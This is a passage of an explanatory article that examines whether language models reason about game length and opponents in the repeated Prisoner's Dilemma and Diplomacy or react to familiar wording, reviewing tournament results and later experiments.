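# Do language models adapt their strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Diplomacy, or repeat learned patterns?

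## The two games and what a good player would change

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect, and Diplomacy is a seven-player board game about forming alliances and deciding when to break them. Researchers have had large language models play both to see how they act when the outcome depends on other players. The models change their play when the length of the game, the opponent, the payoffs or the wording changes, but researchers disagree about why. A model may be working out which strategy suits the new situation. It may instead be reacting to phrases that resemble its training text, or following a standing tendency to cooperate or defect that works better in some situations than others.

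Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, gave two models the same prompt for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on 2.2 per cent of its moves, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 95.7 per cent. Defection earns more when the game is likely to end so soon, so Gemini's play fits the situation better than GPT-4o mini's. The percentages don't show how either model chose its moves.

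A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict how passages continue, which teaches it much of what people have written about a subject. They then tune it with example answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks whose answers a computer can check. This tuning changes how the model responds, such as how agreeable it is or how long it reasons before answering. Either stage could affect how often it cooperates, and Payne and Alloui-Cros compared models from different companies partly to see whether different training would produce different styles of play.

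Both games appear often in that body of writing. A Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025). When Payne and Alloui-Cros used a model to help write the code for their tournaments, they discovered how well models had learned this literature. Writing on Diplomacy includes decades of hobby magazines, rulebooks from 1959 to 2000 archived online in The Diplomatic Pouch's *Diplomacy Rules*, and discussions on the newsgroup rec.games.diplomacy. But rules and discussions don't necessarily contain good strategic advice. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) found that models left their pieces in place far too often, and suggested that this might be because there was too little training text on Diplomacy strategy.

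### A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Four payoffs define the game. A player who defects against a cooperator receives T, the temptation, while the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. Two cooperators receive R each, the reward, and two defectors receive P each, the punishment. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the customary values of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell here the row player's points come first:

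| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is therefore always the best response, the choice that earns the most given what the other player does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point, when each could have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection alone rises from 3 points to 5.

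"Earns most" refers to the player's own total. Someone who cares about the other player's points may have a good reason to cooperate even in a single-round game. In these tournaments, though, the prompt asked the models to maximise their total score.

The Prisoner's Dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested robbers, each of whom can confess or stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia also presents the game through a different story, in which Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each must decide whether to hand theirs over. Keeping the cap corresponds to confessing, and the payoffs fall in the same order. A player who reasons from payoffs should act the same way in both stories, but one who has only read a lot about prisoners might not. Several experiments on language models rely on this difference.

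### Repetition, and whether anyone knows the last round

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a move can affect how the opponent behaves later, so defection is no longer the obvious choice. A strategy in this repeated game is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. Two simple strategies appear throughout this research. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but if the opponent defects once, it defects for the rest of the game.

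Tit-for-tat became famous when it scored highest in a tournament of computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit. It won again when sixty-three entrants who knew the first results tried to beat it. Its success depended on the strategies it faced, and no strategy is best against every possible set of opponents. In a close replication two decades after Axelrod's book, it came fourteenth of fifty. Even so, language models have picked up the vocabulary of this research. Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning before one of its moves included praise for tit-for-tat as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving", three of the qualities Axelrod had credited for its success.

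Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. The tenth round is a single Prisoner's Dilemma, so both will defect. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

The argument is fragile because each player must be certain that the other is rational, that the other is equally certain, and so on, even after watching the other cooperate for several rounds. If the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, cooperating until near the end can be part of an equilibrium. People play roughly this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they play long games of fixed length much as they play games with no announced end, except in the final few rounds.

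Backward induction also leads to the wrong strategy against a program that follows a fixed rule. Over ten known rounds against tit-for-tat, the best response is to cooperate nine times and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. A model that cooperates in a game with a known last round may therefore be playing badly against one opponent and almost perfectly against another, and a cooperation rate pooled across opponents does not distinguish the two cases.

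### When cooperation pays

Many experiments avoid the known last round by ending the game at random. After each round it stops with a fixed termination probability and otherwise goes on. The chance that it goes on is the continuation probability, written δ, and it measures how much the future counts. (Authors differ in their notation. The letter p stands for the chance of another round in the Stanford Encyclopedia and for the chance of stopping in Payne and Alloui-Cros, so anyone comparing the two has to turn one of them round.)

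Take grim trigger as the opponent. A player who always cooperates receives R in the first round, R again with probability δ, R a third time with probability δ², and so on. The expected total is

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once receives T, and from then on faces an opponent who never cooperates again. The best reply to that is to keep defecting for P a round, so the expected total is

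T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation does at least as well when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the gap between exploiting a partner and being stuck in mutual defection.

Tit-for-tat forgives, which opens another way to take advantage of it. Because it looks back only one round, a player can defect, accept one round of punishment while cooperating, and find it ready to cooperate again. Alternating in this way earns T, then S, then T, for an expected total of (T + δS) / (1 − δ²). Setting this against R / (1 − δ), which equals (R + δR) / (1 − δ²), shows that steady cooperation does at least as well when

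δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S) = (5 − 3) / (3 − 0) = 2/3.

The earlier condition of 0.5 still applies, since a player could also defect against tit-for-tat forever, but 2/3 is stricter. No other deviation needs checking, because tit-for-tat's next move depends only on the player's last one. Anyone who finds it worth defecting once will therefore do best either by continuing to defect or by cooperating until tit-for-tat cooperates again and then defecting again.

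Payne and Alloui-Cros ran tournaments with termination probabilities of 10, 25 and 75 per cent. These are the expected totals against tit-for-tat in a game without a maximum length:

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Average rounds | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
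| 75% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

At 10 and 25 per cent, δ is above both thresholds, and cooperation is a best response to either reciprocating strategy. At 75 per cent, δ is below both, and no opponent's strategy could make steady cooperation a best response. A player who always defects against someone who opens by cooperating gets 5 points in the first round and at least 1 in each later round. That comes to at least 5.33, compared with 4 for unbroken mutual cooperation.

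Payne and Alloui-Cros took the classical prediction to be that cooperation falls as the termination probability rises. They compared probabilities of 10 and 25 per cent and also tested the extreme case. For a player who knows that the opponent is tit-for-tat, the best response is the same at 10 and 25 per cent, but its advantage is smaller at 25 per cent, where alternating between defection and cooperation earns only about half a point less.

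Uncertainty about the opponent is a better reason for caution. Suppose the other player is either grim trigger or a program that always defects. Cooperating first and then copying the opponent scores 1 point less than constant defection against the program that always defects, because it exploits the first move. Against grim trigger, the same approach scores 16 points more than constant defection when δ is 0.9 and 4 more when δ is 0.75. Opening with cooperation is therefore worth trying if the chance of meeting grim trigger is at least 1 in 17 in the longer game, or 1 in 5 in the shorter one. At 75 per cent termination, it is not worth trying even if the opponent is certain to be grim trigger. A moderate fall in cooperation between 10 and 25 per cent termination could reflect either sensible caution or inconsistency, but at 75 per cent a good player would change its play against every opponent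 that reciprocates.

Defection is the best strategy against an opponent that does not reciprocate, however long the game is. Cooperating with a program that always defects, always cooperates or tosses a coin does not change its later moves. A good player in these tournaments therefore considers both the termination probability and the opponent's past moves, and defects regardless of the termination probability if the opponent does not respond to the player's moves.

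But the matches had a hard limit of 30 rounds, and in principle backward induction works whenever both players know an upper bound on the length, however distant. Payne and Alloui-Cros list the termination probability among the contents of each prompt, but not the limit, so the models may not have known about it. The limit mattered little anyway, because even with a 10 per cent termination probability, a match had only a 4.7 per cent chance of reaching round 30.

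### Diplomacy

Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, takes place on a map of Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each lead one great power: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. They draw the powers at random, and that draw is the only element of chance in the sixth edition of the official rulebook, *The Rules of Diplomacy* (Renegade Game Studios, 2023).

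Thirty-four of the map's provinces are supply centres. Each power starts with three, except Russia, which has four, and twelve begin unoccupied. A power may keep as many armies and fleets as it has centres, so its forces grow or shrink as it gains or loses them. The first power to control 18 centres wins. Survivors can agree to share a draw instead, and the 2023 rules also let players stop after a set number of turns or hours and give victory to whoever has the most centres. The best strategy depends on which ending applies. A leader with 12 centres should hold its position on the last turn of a game with a turn limit, but has to keep expanding if winning requires 18.

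Each turn of Diplomacy begins with players talking, in public or in private. They then write orders for their pieces in secret and reveal them together. A piece can hold, move to a neighbouring province, or support another piece, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. All pieces are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so an attacker without support cannot dislodge a defender.

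Pieces of equal strength block each other, but support can break the deadlock. An army that moves from Marseilles into Burgundy with the support of an army in Paris attacks with a strength of two and drives out an unsupported defender. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) allows the supporting piece to belong to a different player. This makes negotiation worthwhile, because two neighbours who support each other can break through where neither could alone. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Introduction to Diplomacy* describes the aim as being "on the long side of the odds" whenever several powers attack one.

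Promises in Diplomacy are not binding. In an example from the 2023 rulebook, Russia has an army in Prussia and tells Germany that it will leave. Germany orders its army from Berlin to Prussia and its fleet from Kiel to Berlin. But Russia lied, and its army stays. The German army therefore cannot enter Prussia, and the fleet cannot enter Berlin because the army is still there.

Diplomacy resembles the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in that keeping a promise is like cooperating and breaking one is like defecting. But a betrayed Diplomacy player may be too weak to retaliate or out of the game, and the five other players have seen the betrayal and can draw their own conclusions. Only one power can reach 18 centres, so a player who wants to win outright must eventually turn on an ally or outgrow one.

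Players call the version with messages full-press Diplomacy and the version without them no-press. In no-press games, players can signal only through their orders, so they show goodwill by supporting someone's attack or leaving a border empty. Researchers can compare the two versions to separate skill at moving pieces from skill at negotiating.

### Why the best move in Diplomacy is hard to find

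In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you can find the best response to a known opponent with a few lines of algebra. In Diplomacy, that is possible only in small parts of the board. An army in Paris can move to any of four provinces or hold, which makes five options before counting support orders. If each of the 22 pieces on the opening board had just five options, the players could combine them in about 2.4 quadrillion ways on the first turn.

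Another obstacle is that some positions have no single best order. Suppose a French army stands next to two undefended German supply centres, and a single German army can reach either. If both armies head for the same centre, they block each other and Germany loses nothing. If they head for different ones, France takes a centre. Either side can exploit a predictable choice by the other, so when the centres are equally valuable, the equilibrium is for both to choose at random. We can therefore tell almost nothing about how well France's player reasoned from its order on a given turn. With five other powers and promises that may not hold, the value of a move also depends on guesses about the other players, whether people or models, that nobody can check in advance.

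This makes adaptation harder to prove. Adaptation means changing how one plays because the best move has changed, and in Diplomacy a researcher usually cannot tell whether it has. Experiments rely on indirect measures such as centres held, games won or the share of pieces left standing still. A model might improve on all of these because it understood its position better, or because it was instructed to attack and attacking happened to work against the opponents it met. Luck in how the other six powers behave also adds noise. To limit this noise, Duffy and colleagues had each model they benchmarked play France in 20 games against the same six opponents, and for some questions they replayed a single critical turn dozens of times.

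Duffy and colleagues count Diplomacy's complexity as an advantage and argue that the game is too open-ended for a model to succeed by memorisation. That is plausible for the middle of a game, where the exact position has probably never occurred before. It is less convincing for the opening, which always starts with the same 22 pieces in the same places and which hobbyists have discussed for decades. Even in a new position, a model can attack its nearest neighbour or stay loyal to its first ally because players tended to do so in the games in its training text.

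## The case that models adapt their strategy

The best response in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is known, so a researcher can check whether a model's play moves towards it. Payne and Alloui-Cros make the fullest case that it does. They argue that a language model decides how to play by weighing how long the game is likely to last and what kind of opponent it faces. Familiarity with the literature would not count against this view, because someone who has read Axelrod's case for cooperating still has to notice that it assumes a long game, and that a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round makes for a short one.

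### The seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven evolutionary tournaments of five phases each. Between phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them. Six of the tournaments began with 24 agents, made up of two copies each of ten programmed strategies and of two language models. Every agent met every other agent once per phase. With 24 agents, that made 276 matches.

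The ten programs included tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Generous tit-for-tat overlooks one defection in ten, and suspicious tit-for-tat defects first, then copies the opponent. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. Gradual answers each new defection with as many defections as it has received so far, then cooperates twice. Prober defects once early to test whether the opponent retaliates. Alternator and Random ignore the opponent. The most elaborate program, Bayesian, keeps a running estimate of which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best response to the most likely one.

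Two tournaments, at termination probabilities of 10 and 25 per cent, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Four used the newer GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of these were run at 10, 25 and 75 per cent. In the fourth, also at 10 per cent, the researchers put a Random agent back into the population at every phase, as a kind of mutation. The last tournament, again at 10 per cent, had 20 agents, with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and Random. The language models were small and cheap even by the standards of September 2025, when the paper appeared.

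Before each move, a model received the rules and payoffs, the termination probability and the record of the current match. It had to write a short rationale and then a single letter, C or D. It had no memory of earlier matches and nobody told it who the opponent was.

After each phase, the researchers calculated how many copies of each strategy would go forward:

new copies = old copies × (the strategy's points per move ÷ the average strategy's points per move)²

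They rounded the results and then added or removed agents to restore the original total. A strategy with two copies that scores 20 per cent above average gets 2 × 1.2² = 2.88, which rounds to three. One that scores 10 per cent above average gets 2.42, which rounds to two, so small advantages like this don't change the population.

### How cooperation changed with the length of the game

These are the percentages of moves on which each model cooperated:

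| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% termination | 63.1 | 80.9 | – |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3 | 80.2 | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 | – |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 | – |
| Newer models, 10% with mutation | 84.4 | 87.3 | – |
| Three companies, 10% | 92.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rates roughly match the strategy that the payoffs favour. It cooperated on most moves at 10 and 25 per cent termination, where δ is above both thresholds for cooperating with a reciprocating opponent, and almost never cooperated at 75 per cent, where δ is below both. GPT-4o mini did not make this switch.

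But Payne and Alloui-Cros tested no termination probability between 25 and 75 per cent. With these payoffs, steady cooperation stops being the best response to tit-for-tat once that probability passes a third, and to grim trigger once it passes a half. The three figures would be the same whether Gemini switched near those thresholds or treated any game likely to end after one round as a single round.

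Each condition ran only once, but the mutation tournament repeated the 10 per cent setting with nearly the same starting population, and both models' rates were within a percentage point of their earlier ones. Gemini made nearly 1,400 moves at 75 per cent, so chance can't explain a fall of 75 points. The 8-point fall between 10 and 25 per cent is harder to interpret. In the 10 per cent tournament, Alternator and Random died out, leaving a more cooperative field, while at 25 per cent every strategy kept its two copies to the end. Gemini may have cooperated less at 25 per cent partly because it kept meeting opponents that defected.

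The populations changed most at 75 per cent, where Gemini grew from two copies to 16 and GPT-4o mini disappeared after two phases. At 10 per cent, where cooperation is advantageous, GPT-4o mini grew from two copies to three, Gemini stayed at two and Bayesian rose to seven. In the three-company tournament, Gemini and Bayesian finished with six copies each, Claude with five and GPT-4o mini with three.

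Success of this kind doesn't require reasoning. When the termination probability was 75 per cent, the only other survivor was suspicious tit-for-tat, which grew from two copies to eight. That program plays the same way whatever the termination probability, and its opening defection happens to be right in very short games. At 10 per cent it shrank to one copy, while Gemini's population held up in both settings. The evidence for adaptation is that Gemini changed its play between tournaments, and its final population in any one tournament adds little.

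Gemini also adapted less precisely to particular opponents than its overall rates suggest. With a 10 per cent termination probability, the best response to grim trigger is to cooperate throughout, but Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated on only 70 per cent of its moves against it. Grim trigger never defects first, so Gemini must have broken the cooperation. It averaged 21.9 points a match, while steady cooperation would have earned about 29.

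Some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's improvement against win-stay, lose-shift was luck. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that it scored 37.7 points a match against this program, compared with 29.3 for the older Gemini, and they credit the newer model's steadier cooperation. But no strategy can expect more than about 30 points a match against win-stay, lose-shift, so the 20 matches behind the 37.7 must have run longer than average. A player who always defects earns 5 points and 1 point in alternate rounds, for an expected 29.7 points a match once the 30-round limit is counted, and a player who always cooperates can expect 28.7.

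### The conditional cooperation profile

A cooperation rate combines rounds played in different situations, so Payne and Alloui-Cros also calculated each model's "strategic fingerprint", its probability of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For example, one of the four probabilities is the share of rounds following mutual cooperation in which the model cooperated again.

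The table gives the profiles in per cent, with two programs for comparison:

| Player | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98.1 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 12.2 |
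| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99.2 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 99.5 | 18.5 | 55.9 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 100 | 16.7 | no cases | no cases |

In Gemini's row at 10 per cent, the model defected less than once in a hundred rounds after both players had cooperated. If the opponent then defected, Gemini cooperated in the next round only 3.4 per cent of the time. After defecting against a cooperator, it went back to cooperating about one time in five, whereas tit-for-tat would always have done so. After mutual defection, it cooperated about one time in twelve. This is close to grim trigger with occasional second chances. The strategy protects a player from exploitation, but it scores poorly after any defection in a match with tit-for-tat, which would have resumed cooperating once the player did.

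At 75 per cent, every value in the row drops to zero. Between 10 and 25 per cent, Gemini became slightly less willing to forgive an opponent or to return to cooperation after its own defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that it was adapting to a shorter game, but the differences are small, and the paper doesn't give the number of cases behind them.

GPT-4o mini's 95.7 per cent cooperation rate at 75 per cent termination is weak evidence that its strategy changed. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that the strategy collapsed into "pure, unconditional cooperation" when the game became very short, but the model's responses were almost the same as at 25 per cent termination, and it still usually retaliated when an opponent exploited it. Opening moves, however, rose from a quarter of all moves at 25 per cent termination to three quarters at 75 per cent. Because GPT-4o mini always opened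 with cooperation, its cooperation rate would have risen even if it had followed the same rule. The rate is also based on just 194 moves. The model failed to adapt, but there is little sign that it adapted in the wrong direction.

### What the models wrote about time and opponents

The tournaments produced 31,949 written rationales, one for each move by a language model. Payne and Alloui-Cros drew a random tenth of them and had two other language models, a version of Gemini Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, code each one. The coders marked whether a rationale mentioned the length of the game, explicitly or implicitly, and whether it modelled the opponent. Where the two coders agreed, about 95 per cent of Gemini's rationales mentioned the length, against 76 per cent of OpenAI's. Both discussed the opponent in about three quarters. (The paper's separate counts for each termination probability add up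 to lower figures for length, about 70 and 58 per cent, and it does not explain the difference.)

The connection between the rationales and the moves is more informative than the totals. When the game had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time if it mentioned the game's length and 81.6 per cent if it didn't. When the chance was 75 per cent, it mentioned the length in 146 of 148 coded rationales and cooperated after only one of them. In that one, it miscalculated the expected length as 4 rounds instead of 1.33, then reasoned sensibly from the wrong number and cooperated in the opening round. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat this as a strong clue that the reasoning shapes the decision, since a model that picked its move first and justified it afterwards would have had no reason to make this mistake. This is a good example, but only one, and testing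 whether written reasoning causes the move in general would require an experiment that alters the reasoning.

OpenAI's models, by contrast, cooperated more often when their rationales mentioned the length of the game (91 per cent of the time) than when they didn't (84 per cent). In one match where the chance of the game ending was 75 per cent, GPT-4o mini noted that this was high but still cooperated, arguing that doing so "could foster trust".

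Gemini also seemed to pay less attention to its opponent when a match was likely to end soon. It discussed the opponent in 92 per cent of coded rationales when the chance of the match ending after each round was 10 per cent, but in only 30 per cent when the chance was 75 per cent. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this further evidence of strategic thinking, because an opponent's likely reactions matter less when there will probably be no next round. A simpler explanation is that Gemini usually had no history to discuss, since three quarters of moves at the 75 per cent setting are opening moves.

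Some rationales show a model working out its opponent's strategy. After seven moves against Alternator, Gemini described the pattern, predicted a defection and defected, adding that defection would benefit it even if the prediction was wrong. But the coders disagreed about what counts as modelling an opponent. The Gemini coder required a hypothesis about the opponent's type, while Claude accepted any reaction to earlier moves, such as cooperating because the opponent just had, so a model that wrote out the rule of tit-for-tat would count as modelling its opponent under Claude's standard.

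### Could memory do the same work?

Payne and Alloui-Cros accept that the models know the literature well. They argue that the models could not have relied on this knowledge alone, or memorised the right sequence of moves, because the tournaments put them in situations the literature does not cover. The end of each match was uncertain, three of the programs behaved partly at random, and in many matches the opponent was another language model.

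This rules out a memorised script, but not a memorised rule. Tit-for-tat gives a move for every possible history, against any opponent, and does not require knowing when the game will end. "Defect if the game is nearly over" applies just as widely, and it is a standard lesson of the research on repeated games. The models could easily have recalled both rules, since they saw the usual payoffs, chose between the letters C and D, and often named the Prisoner's Dilemma in their rationales. To apply the second rule, a model still has to recognise that a stated 75 per cent chance of ending means the game is nearly over, which Gemini did and GPT-4o mini did not. That is a real difference in behaviour, but making the connection takes much less reasoning than working out a strategy from the payoffs.

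Gemini reached its highest cooperation rate, 92.5 per cent, in the three-company tournament, which was meant to be the most novel setting. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that it recognised opponents more sophisticated than simple programs and played "nice" as a result, but its profile suggests otherwise. After mutual cooperation it continued to cooperate 99.2 per cent of the time, the same rate as in the ordinary 10 per cent tournament, and after other outcomes it remained unforgiving. The field contained fewer agents that defected first, with no Alternator, Prober or suspicious tit-for-tat and Random down to one copy by the second phase, so a model with a fixed rule would also have cooperated more.

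Payne and Alloui-Cros's other argument is that the companies' models behaved differently even though they had all presumably read the same literature. One learned to track how long the game was likely to last, and another learned to trust other players. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence of reasoning. It does show that the models weren't all repeating the same learned pattern, but different training could also have given them different habits. Their own explanation of GPT-4o mini is closer to this second account, since they think it can reason strategically but that "its basic tendency is to err on the side of generosity". The case for adaptation to the length of the game therefore rests on Gemini, and mainly on what Gemini 2.5 Flash did at 75 per cent.

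### Evolutionary tests with newer models

An evolutionary tournament can change a population without any agent in it changing its strategy, so later studies of this kind vary in how much evidence of adaptation they can add. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with a method that Willis and colleagues introduced in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025). Each model wrote 25 strategies in advance for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and turned them into computer programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds without further input from the models. Populations of 12 agents then evolved, with better-scoring attitudes more likely to spread, until only one attitude remained.

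When strategies started in equal numbers and no moves were accidental, cooperative ones won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Payne and Alloui-Cros found Gemini aggressive and OpenAI cooperative, and these results fit that pattern less closely than Zúñiga Bolívar says. With the plainest prompt and equal starting numbers, aggressive strategies won about 2 per cent of runs for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and the two Gemini models differed significantly from each other. The study never varied the length of the game, so it can't show whether newer models respond to game length.

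In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had models play a game where players give up something so that others gain more, and let them revise their strategies between generations. Half the agents survived each round of selection and advised their replacements. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that this design can't rule out that the rewritten strategies drifted in one direction regardless of which agents survived, so the later study added a comparison group without selection.

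### More direct tests of the length of the game

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, came closer to the thresholds. They gave six models the instructions from an experiment with people, with payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10. Steady cooperation is then a best response to grim trigger when δ is at least 35/65, or 0.54, and to tit-for-tat when it is at least 35/55, or 0.64. A good player facing either should defect at δ = 0 and 0.5 and cooperate at 0.75. These were the percentages of cooperative moves:

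| Players | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| Six models together | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| o1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

People cooperated more as the probability of another round (δ) rose. No model's cooperation clearly changed between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, where the best response to a reciprocating partner changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated on every move at δ = 0, when there was no chance of another round. When Zheng and colleagues described the same game as lasting exactly one round, Claude cooperated 37.5 per cent of the time, although the payoffs were the same.

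The models in this experiment played one another, and cooperating with a partner that always defects is not worthwhile at any δ. That may justify defection by o1 and DeepSeek-R1 at δ = 0.75, but not Claude's cooperation at δ = 0. The experiment did not include a Gemini model, so it doesn't contradict the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It does show that several stronger models of the period lacked the sensitivity to game length that Gemini seemed to have.

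Newer models have largely stopped cooperating in single-round games. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All except GPT-4o, an older model, defected essentially every time in the standard game. If they also defected in repeated games, their defection would be a fixed habit.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models cooperated on about 10 per cent of moves in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and about 77 per cent when the game repeated with δ = 0.8. GPT-4o made nearly all the cooperative moves in the single round. The other entrants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and a small Qwen model. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each cooperative move raised the pair's combined score by exactly one point, and cooperation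 rates can be calculated from average scores. The prompts did not name the game and gave the actions neutral labels. This is better evidence for adaptation than any of the 2025 tournaments, because the models changed their play in the right direction without seeing the words "cooperate" and "defect". They may still have recognised the game from its payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma either because it is simple or because it is so common in training text.

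Changing the continuation probability had no consistent effect. The models cooperated on about 86 per cent of moves at δ = 0.7, 77 per cent at 0.8 and 84 per cent at 0.9. Tewolde and colleagues describe repeated play as insensitive to δ and note that Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) found the same in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. With these payoffs, both thresholds are exactly 0.5, so the best response to a reciprocating partner is to cooperate at all three values. A model that reasoned perfectly could be just as insensitive to δ, so the result does not establish a failure to adapt. A test at 0.3 or 0.4, with the same neutral tags, would be much more informative.

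Another of their experiments is harder to explain as reasoning about the future. The models changed partners every round and could see how each new partner had behaved before. Cooperation should be easier to sustain when δ is higher, because more rounds are likely and a good reputation is worth more. Instead, cooperation fell as δ rose, from about 54 per cent at 0.7 to 41 per cent at 0.8 and 32 per cent at 0.9, though each combination was run only three times.

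Models' responses to their opponents are stronger evidence of adaptation. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous counterparts and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. A difference that large rules out a fixed rate of cooperation, but a model that only copied its partner's last move would also cooperate much more with generous counterparts.

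## The case that models react to familiar words

If a language model plays differently when its moves are renamed but the payoffs stay the same, then the old names were influencing its choice. Models are trained on a lot of text that praises cooperation, so the word "Cooperate" in a prompt may make them more likely to choose that move, whatever the payoffs are.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, give the strongest form of this view. They tested four models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion and 72 billion. They changed the wording of the Prisoner's Dilemma one step at a time, then looked inside three of the models for a cause. They conclude that "a word-triggered circuit rather than missing competence"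 keeps large models from defecting.

### Five versions of one game

Each model played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt asked it to maximise its own total over many rounds, without giving their number, and listed the moves so far. The model had to answer with a single word. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used five versions of the prompt:

1. The first names the Prisoner's Dilemma, calls it a classic social dilemma and states that the Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.
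2. The second leaves out the statement about the equilibrium.
3. The third drops the name and presents a "two-player decision task" with the same payoffs and the same action labels.
4. The fourth doubles each payoff and adds one, which gives 11, 7, 3 and 1.
5. The fifth replaces Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square.

None of these steps changes the best strategy. Even with the new payoffs, steady cooperation with grim trigger pays from the same continuation probability as before, (11 − 7) / (11 − 3) = 0.5. These are the percentages of moves on which the first of the two copies cooperated:

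| Version | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No equilibrium hint | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

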